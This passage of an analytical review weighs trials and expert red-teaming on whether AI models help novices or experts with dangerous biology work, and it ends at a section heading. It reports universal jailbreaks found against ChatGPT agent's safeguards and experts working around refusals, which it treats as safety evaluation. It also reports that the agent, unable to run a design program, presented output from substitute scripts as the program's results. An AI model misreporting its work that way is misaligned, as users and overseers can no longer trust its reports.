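Ten of the novices, most with degrees in subjects such as English, film or psychology, answered written questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with models and tasks without, so the researchers could compare each person's work under both conditions. The other 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, did longer computing tasks, usually one each. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without models. Time limits ran from 90 minutes for many of the questions to 13 hours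 for the longest task. Participants working with models could consult several from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, after its release, Claude Opus 4.

Zhang and colleagues reported that novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). This figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of answering correctly (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong). After statistical adjustment, accuracy was about 5% without models and just over 17% with them, which gives odds of about 1 to 19 and 1 to 5. Accuracy itself was about 3.4 times higher with models. The gain was only 12 percentage points, less than a third of the 38-point gain with Opus 4 in Anthropic's trial. The reported ratio is still much larger than Anthropic's because the control group scored so low.

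The gains were still large on some question sets. On VCT, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 41% with models and 10% without. Novices with models also outscored experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. On VCT, the experts averaged 22%. But the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while novices had up to 90, with or without models. The extra time did little for novices without models, but experts could probably have used it better.

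#### Worse than the model alone

On most of the sets, the best model working alone did better than the novices who had models to help them. On a molecular biology test, for instance, the best model scored 49% and the novices with models scored 25%. On LAB-Bench, the scores were 61% and 42%.

The participants' comments suggest one reason is that novices have little basis for choosing between conflicting answers. About 83% of those with models tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

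A model's score on VCT clearly overstates what a typical novice got out of the model in 2025. But the novices' score isn't an upper limit on what people can achieve with a model, because someone who copied the best model's answers would have done better than most participants, and people may learn to rely on models more effectively.

The novices did beat the models on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of very hard academic questions, scoring 28% against the best model's 21%. Zhang and colleagues took this as a sign that working back and forth with a model helps on open-ended problems. The result only weakly supports that explanation, because a few participants had found questions from the test posted in full online. The researchers stopped collecting data on the test early for that reason.

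Novices did no measurably better with models on one set, a long virology task on which they scored 53% with them and 58% without. The researchers had given every participant a published paper describing the relevant method, and they suspect this reduced the task from searching the literature to reading one paper. If they are right, much of a model's value to a novice on such tasks may lie in finding the right source. But this was a single task with about 15 participants, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the result cannot show whether this explanation is correct.

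#### Confidence, safeguards and sample size

Models made novices more confident, sometimes without good reason. When participants with models said they were 100% sure, they were right about 45% of the time, compared with about 35% for those without models. A wrong answer has no consequences on a test, but someone following a long procedure may not discover such a mistake until much later.

Zhang and colleagues also stressed that about 90% of participants with models gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. Their conclusion that safeguards hardly hinder this kind of use goes further than the evidence. The percentage comes largely from software that classified participants' written comments, and participants may have had difficulties they didn't mention. The same analysis recorded a model refusal for 22% of participants in the control condition, who were not using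 models. The participants were also answering test questions, many of which a legitimate researcher could ask, so the finding is weak evidence of how models respond to an openly malicious user.

The study has more data than Anthropic's trial, but fewer people than its total of 57 might suggest. The same ten people supplied the answers for six of the eight sets, usually with only one or two of them answering each question. They also knew whether they had a model, which may have affected how hard they tried. Even so, the lower end of the confidence interval is well above 1, and novices with models did better on seven of the eight sets. The study is good evidence that mid-2025 models helped novices with biology questions, but weaker evidence of how much they helped.

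### Anthropic's later trials

By late 2025, Anthropic was already applying ASL-3 safeguards to its strongest models, so another novice trial would have changed little. It instead tested whether models could help people with PhDs, a question relevant to its higher threshold, ASL-4. In the virology trial that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, PhD-level participants wrote a complete laboratory protocol for a difficult task. Deloitte designed the trial and its rubric, which lists 18 possible critical failures.

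Anthropic decided in advance that an uplift of more than two times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures among people using the model, would be an important signal. With Opus 4.5, participants scored 66.8%, an uplift of 1.97 times, and made an average of 5.8 critical failures. The ratio implies that the control group scored about 34%, so one more percentage point would have taken the model group to the twofold threshold. The model group had ten people and the control group had eleven, far too few for a one-point difference to be meaningful.

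The average score with a model rose by 17 points from the Opus 4 trial to the Opus 4.5 trial, but the uplift barely changed because the control group's score rose too. Participants with Opus 4 scored 49.8%, an uplift of 1.82 times. They had two days for the task, while those with Opus 4.5 had four. The control group's implied score was about 27% in the shorter trial and 34% in the longer one. Some of the 17 points must have come from the extra time, so Anthropic was right to compare each model group with its own control group. But if the concern is whether anyone can write a working protocol, the score matters more than the ratio.

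In April 2026, Anthropic published results from the same kind of trial for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

| Model | Average critical failures, out of 18 | Reported uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.57 | 1.32 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 8.36 | 1.82 times |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.8 (5.6 in the April 2026 report) | 1.97 times |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.6 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4.3 | – |

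Critical failures are trending downward, but people using Opus 4.6 made more of them than people using the older Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 group had three days instead of four, although both groups were limited to 16 hours of work. With about ten people per group, chance could also explain the difference.

Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 critical failures would have counted as an important signal in November 2025, when the limit was 4.5. By April, Anthropic considered only an average below 1.8 notable, on the grounds that the protocol was already known and published. There is a reasonable case for the stricter limit, because a single critical failure is enough to make the procedure fail. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, fewer than 1% of protocols would have none at an average of 4.3, compared with about 15% at an average of 1.8. Real errors are not independent,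 but the calculation suggests that a protocol with four or five critical failures is still far from working. Still, a limit is much less useful as a warning if the company can change it before a model crosses it.

No participant produced a complete protocol. The best attempt with Mythos Preview had two critical failures, as did the best with Opus 4.6. Anthropic also had the model do the task alone five times. It averaged 4.0 critical failures, about the same as biologists using it, so here too people added little to what the model could do alone.

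#### Fewer comparisons in 2026

Anthropic then moved away from this design. It ran no human trials for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 because the model was no more capable overall than Mythos Preview. It also said it was focusing on tests for the higher threshold, since it already applied the novice-level protections to its leading models by default.

The tests that Anthropic listed in June for Claude Mythos 5 included several smaller exercises instead of the virology protocol trial. Five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and an experienced user of AI models, wrote attack scenarios, and every plan had critical gaps. In another exercise, seven chemists with PhDs worked with the model and three worked with only the internet. Anthropic reported significant uplift, but a control group of three can support only a very rough estimate.

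In another exercise, six biologists each worked with an expert in using AI models to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Two of the three teams with a general microbiologist outperformed all three teams with a plant disease specialist. When Anthropic repeated the exercise in September for Claude Mythos 5.1, with five teams, the specialists did slightly better. Both results are consistent with the model making up for much of a generalist's missing knowledge, but every team had the model, so neither exercise measures uplift directly. Seven of the nine participants in September said the task would have been impossible without the model, but the exercise did not test this.

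*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong post about Anthropic's chemical and biological ("CB") assessment, agreed that the model was probably below the higher threshold. It objected that this conclusion depended too heavily on the subjective judgements of a few experts, and that no outside organisation had checked it.

Anthropic's public statements became firmer even as it had fewer controlled comparisons to support them. In 2025 it could not rule out that Opus 4 gave novices significant help. In 2026, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* stated that Claude Fable 5, released alongside Mythos 5, "could provide significant uplift" to a malicious actor. The stronger wording may well be correct, since the models had improved a great deal. But the only comparison with an internet-only group in the June results involved ten chemists, all with PhDs,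 so those results added no controlled evidence about novices.

### What a written plan can show

In a planning trial, unlike on VCT, novices have to come up with their own questions, put the steps in order and decide when the plan is good enough. An early mistake can spoil everything that follows. The control group also shows how far people can get without the model, which a model's test score can't show. Zhang and colleagues' study falls between VCT and a planning trial, because its participants could use their own time and judgement but mostly worked on questions that experts had written.

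Anthropic called text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, which also involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence. Leaving these out probably makes a model look more dangerous than it is, because a novice with a good plan would still need them to carry it out. Graders can judge whether a plan looks right, but nobody tests it in practice, so it may gain points for a step that would fail or lose points for an unusual one that would work.

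Other features of the trials could make a model look less dangerous than it is. Participants had hours or days, whereas a determined attacker could spend months. Contractors had no strong reason to persist after a failure or to seek help from someone with more experience. Most had not practised using the models for this purpose, and Zhang and colleagues' results show how much of a model's ability a novice can leave unused. Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates came from a probabilistic model. Zhang and colleagues tested only digital tasks and called the effect of models on novices in a physical laboratory an urgent open question.

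## Trials of novices working in a laboratory

Very few researchers have watched novices attempt the laboratory work itself. Until 2026, the published trials were small or short. The first large trial found that novices with the best models of mid-2025 were no more likely to finish a demanding series of experiments than novices with only the internet. Hardly anyone in either group finished, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect.

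### Early trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the small trials, held at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre. Ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five had only the internet, and the other five also had ChatGPT running o1, an OpenAI model older than any in the 2025 claims. The work took about three days, and everyone could try twice.

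On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. A laboratory analysis then found the protein in samples from three people with ChatGPT and two without. Even the two-person gap on the first attempt is weak evidence that ChatGPT helped, because if it made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the ChatGPT group's favour about a quarter of the time.

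Experts also stepped in when participants got stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what novices can do alone. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task separated the groups poorly, since most people could complete it without a model. They recommended adding obstacles, such as a tighter time limit, and recording where people go wrong instead of seeking statistical significance. For example, while designing the study, they found that a version of ChatGPT with voice and video often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its long answers slowed people down.

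In December 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute said in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that novices in its internal studies "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with a model's help, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. The institute did not say how many people took part, how many succeeded or how a group without a model did. At Los Alamos, three of the five people without a model also finished, so success with a model isn't evidence of uplift. For written work, the institute did report that non-experts with models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol.

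### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the large trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Half came from biological fields, so many were new to the laboratory but not to biology. The group is a reasonable match for the people described in the companies' thresholds.

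The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to also use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 were available from the start, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available once they came out in August. The models ran without safety classifiers, the additional programs that companies use to block dangerous exchanges. The trial therefore tested several of the models behind the 2025 claims, with fewer restrictions than the public faced.

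Participants had 39 sessions of four hours each to attempt five tasks, which together represent the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three "core" tasks were keeping human cells alive and growing, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The other two were measuring out tiny volumes of liquid accurately and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions. Participants had to work out which materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked. They could not ask anyone for help, online or in person.

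The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The researchers had registered their main measure before the trial began and their full analysis plan before they learned which group was which. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, provided some of the funding and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, but it had no authority over the design. Because the judging was blind and the plan was registered, this funding gives little reason to doubt the result.

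Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Hong and colleagues tested whether models had increased the completion rate and got a P value of 0.759. This means that if models had no effect, about three trials in four would produce a result at least as favourable to the group with models as this one.

The rates for the individual tasks, published in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, mostly lean slightly towards the models:

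| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

The largest difference was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059, just above the conventional 0.05 threshold). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (P = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker than it looks, because leaving out people who missed sessions can undo the balance created by random assignment, and the researchers tested several tasks without adjusting for the higher chance of a false positive. Models probably did help with growing cells, since people who had them also succeeded about six days sooner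 on average and needed fewer attempts.

### What nine completions can show

The researchers sized the trial on the assumption that 18.8% of participants would complete the core tasks without models and 40.4% with them, or about 14 and 31 people. Only five people completed them without models and four with them, so two more successes in the model group would have put it ahead.

If the models had doubled the odds of finishing, nine or ten people with models would have been expected to finish, instead of the four who did. The researchers calculated that a trial with so few completions had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Since five people in the control group finished, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 13 people with models had finished, which is about two and a half times the control group's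 rate.

Unlike Anthropic's planning trial, this one could have detected a very large effect, but it showed no sign of one. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the completion rate with models to the rate without them is 0.24 to 2.62, so models might have cut the rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Even at the upper end, only about 17% of novices with models would finish.

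#### The pooled estimate

After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. The model assumes that the effects of AI on different tasks are related, so tasks that many people completed help estimate the effect on tasks that few completed. They estimated a 1.42-fold increase in success on a "typical" task of this kind, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true effect is positive.

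This is the best single estimate from the trial, but it covers only one task, and making a virus requires success at all of them. For the core sequence, the same method gave 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35), even though participants with models completed the sequence slightly less often than those without. The estimate is above 1 because the method draws on their better results elsewhere, especially in cell culture. That is reasonable if models help with all the tasks in similar ways, but less so if they are good at explaining how to look after cells and bad at choosing DNA.

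The researchers also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew that the planned one had little statistical power. They tried several versions of the statistical model and got broadly similar pooled results, which is some reassurance. Because the interval includes 1, the models may not have helped at all. Its upper limit makes an effect larger than 2.6-fold on a typical task unlikely, which is hard to reconcile with the claim by Hendrycks and Hiscott that public models raise the risk of an attack "by orders of magnitude".

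#### Progress short of completion

The researchers also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with models was ahead at 21 steps, all except the final step of assembling DNA. Active Site reports 16 of 17 steps in its own summary, presumably because it divided the tasks differently.

The score of 21 out of 22 is weaker evidence than it looks because the steps are not separate tests. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for several steps. A second statistical analysis avoids this double counting by using only the furthest step each person reached. It estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further. This is moderately good evidence that models help novices begin difficult work and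 get through some of it.

How much that matters depends on why people stopped, which can't be determined from the trial. Someone who ran out of time after eight weeks might finish in twelve, and a model that speeds up the early steps would then help them finish sooner. But a person stuck on a step that neither they nor the model could manage might never finish.

Some conditions made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials they needed, and never had to join the tasks into one continuous process. The researchers also simplified the DNA task and chose a virus that is relatively easy to make. Other conditions made the work harder, since participants could not study the tasks at home, write to an expert or post a question on a forum. Most of these conditions applied to both groups, so they affect how many people finished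 more than the difference between the groups.

### What forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute had asked 77 people to predict the outcome before the results were in. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe the answers of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecasts for completing the core tasks were:

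| | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists knew the work best, but their forecasts were the least accurate. They may have forgotten how hard it is to begin without a teacher. Their median is imprecise because there were only 17 of them, but it is still a reason not to rely on specialists' intuitions about what beginners can do. Every group also expected models to help much more than they did. The trial has little power to detect a moderate effect, but a completion rate of 27% or 40% with models would have been obvious.

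The result changed the forecasters' views of the wider danger only slightly. Before the results were known, their median estimate of the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3%. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the results, and the median fell to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates, but by their own count 26 did, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs.

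A small change is reasonable because the question covers laboratory accidents, which don't depend on whether a chatbot can teach a novice, and because a deliberate attack also requires someone who wants to carry it out and can get the materials. The forecasters thought their median estimate would rise to only 0.7% even if 25% of novices in a future trial succeeded with models and 5% succeeded without them. If half succeeded with models, they thought it would rise to 1.3%.

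The forecasters did not expect such results soon. Their median forecast for a repeat of the trial with newer models was that the group with models would have a completion rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may be too low. The forecasters may have overcorrected after just seeing that their previous forecasts were too high, and the institute notes that models' test scores have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

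### Why models did not help more

Models that outscored virologists on written questions gave novices little help with laboratory work. Researchers disagree about whether the novices lacked practical skill, used the models badly or followed wrong advice. The cause affects how long the result will hold, because better models can correct wrong advice and may make up for poor questions, but would have more difficulty making up for a lack of manual skill.

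#### Tacit knowledge

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. This suggests they needed to see how someone holds a pipette or recognises healthy cells, which is difficult to learn from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models were less helpful, while those without access became more convinced that a model would have helped.

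The results for individual tasks fit this explanation less well. Growing cells depends heavily on clean technique and a trained eye, yet more than half of the people with only the internet managed it, and models seemed to help most with this task. Models made no visible difference to the final success rate for assembling DNA, which begins with choosing the right pieces on a computer. If a lack of manual skill were the whole problem, models would probably have helped more with assembling DNA than with growing cells.

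In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, an October 2026 article for SecureBio, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the term "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. Beginners can learn to use a pipette or keep their work sterile within days with supervision, or weeks without it, but diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. Jia and colleagues point to the many students and amateurs, including some at secondary school, who learn the basic skills, and conclude that inexperience is a weak defence against misuse.

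The trial partly supports this argument. About four in five participants learned to measure small volumes accurately, and most learned to grow cells. But students usually have teachers, and participants working alone for 156 hours rarely completed the later tasks. The argument also depends on the claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic skills, which the trial did not test. The trial shows that novices can easily acquire some supposedly tacit skills, but not that they can then complete the whole process.

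#### Poor use of the models

Participants may also have used the models less effectively than they could have. All of them had four hours of general training in using AI before the trial. Those with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% of them never uploaded an image. A photograph can be the easiest way to ask about a dish of cells that looks strange. In the written tests by Zhang and colleagues, novices also often did worse than the models they consulted.

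If poor use of the models were the main problem, participants who used them more might be expected to do better. In cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check, Hong and colleagues found no clear link between success and the amount of text exchanged or the number of images uploaded. The UK AI Security Institute did find a link between use and success in its own studies. Neither finding is strong evidence about the effect of use, because keen participants may use a model more and also work harder, and those who are struggling may turn to it more often. The amount of use is also a poor measure of its quality, since a person can send hundreds of vague questions. To find out whether skill with models matters, researchers would have to train some participants much more thoroughly than others and compare the results.

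#### Wrong advice

In November 2026, researchers from SecureBio and RAND published an analysis of what the models had told participants. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) describes how the team read conversations and notebooks from the DNA task. They focused on the computer-based choices that come before the laboratory work, where a model should be most useful.

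The original analysis had recorded that 60 of the 77 people with access to models requested materials for this task, and that 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 then succeeded. On those figures, nearly everyone who requested materials had a workable plan but most failed at the lab work, as the tacit knowledge explanation predicts.

The notebooks show, however, that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By their last attempt, only 33 people were using the right pieces, and four of those had chosen an unsuitable method for joining them, which left 29 whose plan could have worked. Of those 29, 12 succeeded, so the success rate at the bench was 41%, about twice the 21% that the original records imply.

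This is the most direct evidence in the dispute, and it shows that much of the failure happened before manual skill could have mattered. Manual skill is still important, because 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those with an unworkable plan would probably have failed at the bench as well. The people without models also had to choose their DNA, and they did about as well on this task. Bad advice therefore helps to explain why models gave no advantage over a web search, but not why the task was so difficult for everyone.

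Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models had made, and handled badly written prompts much better. A novice's lack of skill in using a model may therefore matter less than it did, and a repeat of the trial might well find more uplift. However, newer models have the most room to improve on questions that older models got wrong, so progress on those questions may overstate general progress. Even with correct advice, novices would still have to do the laboratory work, where more than half of those with a workable plan had failed.

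### Novices and experts

All of these trials involved beginners, but help to experts may matter more. Someone with laboratory experience can ask precise questions and notice wrong answers, and may need help with only one or two steps. A model could therefore become dangerous when used by an expert well before it is much use to a novice. Some past attackers had scientific training. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s, had members with graduate degrees in science, and the FBI attributed the deadly letter attacks of 2001 in the United States to a government biodefence researcher.

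The argument for studying novices is that they vastly outnumber experts, so most of the few people who would ever want to cause mass deaths will have no training in biology. Experts also have less to gain from AI help on steps they already know how to do.

Novices are the right people to study when judging the 2025 claims, because the companies' own thresholds concerned people of modest skill. The objection to studying novices is an objection to those thresholds. If models make experts dangerous before novices, a company that waits for signs of novice uplift will act too late. The Active Site result contains no evidence about experts, so it does not reduce this concern.

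Trials with experts would be harder to run, as Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, explained in a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Experts are harder to recruit than novices, he wrote, and success is harder to define when the research is new. The work would also need closer supervision, since a realistic task for an expert could itself be dangerous. He wants researchers to begin piloting such studies now.

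### A result that came after the claims

The trial's results appeared on 18 February 2026, almost nine months after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 and two months after the last of OpenAI's 2025 statements. No laboratory trial of this size had been published when the companies made their 2025 claims. The result does not contradict their precautionary biology claims, in which they said only that they could not rule out danger. But it makes a more alarming interpretation of those claims much less plausible, namely that the models of mid-2025 had already made novices capable of this work.

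The trial's evidence is stronger for some models than others. Participants could use Claude Opus 4 for all eight weeks but GPT-5 for only about the last two. They could also switch between models, so the trial cannot show how much any one model helped.

Righetti says four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The trial took a team of four more than a year, whereas companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Cost was less of an obstacle. He put it at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

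Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies run on every model. This would work only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, because people would already be using the models by the time a trial produced results. If a company has published a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, a worrying result would come too late to restrict access.

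## Expert red-teaming in biology

In expert red-teaming, specialists in dangerous viruses or biological weapons question a model by hand and judge how much it could help an attacker. A specialist can give an opinion on a new model within days, while a large laboratory trial takes a year or more. Anthropic's *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, an early account of the method, describes more than 150 hours of this work over six months. The experts had to learn how to talk to the model and get past its refusals before they could assess it. Anthropic hoped to turn their knowledge into repeatable automated tests.

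The exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 lasted hours or days:

| Model | Testers | Time | Version tested | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience | Three days | Helpful-only and standard | Would release without ASL-3 safeguards meaningfully increase risk? |
| Claude Opus 4 | One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity | Two days | Several helpful-only versions | Would the model help experts develop new threats? |
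| ChatGPT agent | Signature Science | Not stated | Without safeguards | Could the model help design a new threat? |
| ChatGPT agent | Two SecureBio virologists | About ten hours | Helpful-only | What hazardous information does the model give, and how willingly? |
| ChatGPT agent | Seven biosafety and biosecurity experts | Three to five hours each | Helpful-only | How well does the model do risky tasks, and whom would it help? |
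| Claude Opus 4.5 | One expert in bioengineering and biosecurity | Two days | Helpful-only, from earlier in training | Would the model help experts develop new threats? |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body | At least two to three days | Helpful-only, from earlier in training | Are the model's protocols accurate and its ideas new? |

### What the experts concluded

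The Deloitte team saw substantially more risk from Claude Opus 4 at some stages of acquiring a biological weapon. But Anthropic also reported critical errors that would have stopped "many actors" from succeeding, so some might still have succeeded. The team found Claude Sonnet 4 similar to the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and clearly weaker than Opus 4. Several outside testers told Anthropic that Opus 4 was different in kind from any model they had tested before. Their opinions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been more divided, according to Anthropic's *Strategic Warning for AI Risk*.

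The expert who considered the higher threshold, ASL-4, was less impressed by Opus 4, finding some uplift in at least one place but no overall improvement over a helpful-only Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two verdicts are compatible, because a model that has become better at explaining established methods may be more useful to a novice without being much more useful to an expert who wants to invent something.

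OpenAI reported that Signature Science rated none of its test conversations with ChatGPT agent "Critical". The model was good at summarising published work on new threats, but gave no significant help in designing a new threat that was both feasible and dangerous. Critical is OpenAI's higher threshold, so this result doesn't indicate whether the model had reached High, which concerns novices and known threats.

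The seven experts came closer to answering that question. They tried potentially dangerous tasks with the model and, in a survey afterwards, rated its success at about 7.7 on average on a scale of 1 to 10. They thought it performed about as well as a specialist on tasks that required only an answer. It did worse when it had to operate software or take a series of actions, partly because of technical faults.

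A rating of 7.7 averages impressions of separate tasks. It is not a 77% chance of making a weapon, because a real project needs all of its steps to work. Even if the rating meant that each step had a 77% chance of success, ten independent steps would all succeed only about 7% of the time.

The experts thought the model would most help graduate students and researchers from neighbouring fields, who already have laboratory experience and judgement. It could reduce days of reading to minutes for them. Less experienced users would still need practical skills, and the model gave wrong details that could lead even a semi-experienced person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars. The experts worried most about a resourceful novice who would persist anyway. Their comments are consistent with OpenAI's position that it had no definitive evidence of High capability, but they hardly rule out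 that capability.

The two SecureBio virologists had six and ten years of laboratory experience with highly pathogenic human viruses. They found ChatGPT agent better than earlier models at locating obscure publications and citing them accurately. It could also handle a request with several parts, such as background, experimental design and practical advice, in a single exchange. They also set out to test its willingness to help, but SecureBio had a helpful-only version, so any findings on willingness are of little use for judging the public product.

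In November, an expert found that Claude Opus 4.5 could produce some credible ideas for enhanced biological threats, the first such finding for a Claude model. The model also made fewer critical errors than its predecessors. Anthropic called this a "preliminary early warning sign". Anthropic reported what CAISI had examined but not what it had found. It said only that outside red-teaming as a whole showed some increase in risk, too little to require stronger protections.

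### Red-teaming of safeguards

CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards, using questions that OpenAI supplied. Over four rounds, the UK institute found seven universal attacks, which are methods that get a model to answer many different forbidden questions. The attacks also worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven. OpenAI gave the institute an advantage over an ordinary attacker by sharing the monitoring system's reasoning and the text of the internal policy. FAR.AI, a research organisation, spent 40 hours testing the safeguards and found three partial weaknesses.

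These results are easier to verify than an opinion about uplift, because OpenAI could repeat each attack and see whether it worked. But they measure how hard it is to get dangerous answers out of the model, not how much those answers would help.

OpenAI also asked 16 people with relevant PhDs to get dangerous material out of ChatGPT agent. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and another 69 that they considered safe but worth a second look. Of these 179 sets, 16 scored above OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and in each case OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. Most of the sets the experts considered unsafe therefore scored below the thresholds. The experts may have been too cautious or the thresholds too lenient, but outsiders can't tell which without seeing the conversations.

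### What expert judgement adds to a score

Experts can answer the question a company has to decide. Anthropic, for example, asked the Deloitte team directly whether releasing the model without ASL-3 protections would meaningfully increase risk. By contrast, using a score on a virology test to argue about safeguards requires several assumptions.

Specialists can also judge how serious an error is. An automatic grader might take off one mark for a wrong detail, but someone who has done the work knows whether it would delay the work by an afternoon or several months. The bad advice about DNA in the Active Site trial supports the seven experts' warning about wrong details.

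Following up an odd answer by hand can expose failures that a final score would not show. When SecureBio asked ChatGPT agent to use a biological design program, the agent could not get the program to run. It wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's results.

Experts can also identify dangers that OpenAI's threshold leaves out. The specialists who helped OpenAI map possible routes to an attack warned that a model could help experts with known threats. OpenAI said it had addressed this danger too before launching ChatGPT agent.

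### Why the judgements are hard to check

For both of its Opus 4 exercises, Anthropic asked for a detailed report "rather than a fixed threshold". That is sensible if nobody knows in advance which abilities will matter. But without a threshold, no finding would clearly count as a failure, and readers can't tell how much worse the report would have had to be to change the decision.

Only one person supplied the expert red-teaming verdict on Opus 4 for the higher threshold, and only one supplied the early warning about Opus 4.5. Anthropic does not say whether it was the same person. If it was not, some of the apparent change between the models could come from the two people having different standards. Deloitte's contribution was larger, but its staff had also graded the planning trial, written the weapons knowledge questions and helped to build the long-form virology tasks, so these tests are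 not fully independent confirmation of one another.

Companies don't publish the experts' conversations with the models because some would help an attacker, so readers get a company's summary of an expert's report. Much of the rest could be published safely, including how many experts took part, how their views differed and what would have changed their minds. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests after consulting 23 experts, but it initially covers benchmarks rather than expert red-teaming.

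The exercises also lacked a control group. The seven experts compared ChatGPT agent with other models and resources they knew, but nobody did the same tasks without it. Anthropic's 2026 crop-protection exercise for Claude Mythos 5 relied on an estimate in place of a control group. Two-person teams finished their plans in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the same plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considered this exercise its strongest single sign of capability near the higher threshold, although nobody had tested the estimate.

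Red-teamers also have to guess what a novice could do with the model. The virologists who forecast the Active Site result greatly overestimated this.

OpenAI did include a comparison in one exercise it classed as red-teaming. People without a biosafety background took two one-hour quizzes about known threats, one using only search engines and similar resources and the other using ChatGPT agent as well. On one topic, the average score was 45% without the agent and 51% with it. On the other, it was 38% without the agent and 37% with it. OpenAI had designed the study to look for a large effect and found none. But participants used a version of the agent with safeguards, so the result may reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of capability in the model.

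### Attempts to put numbers on expert opinion

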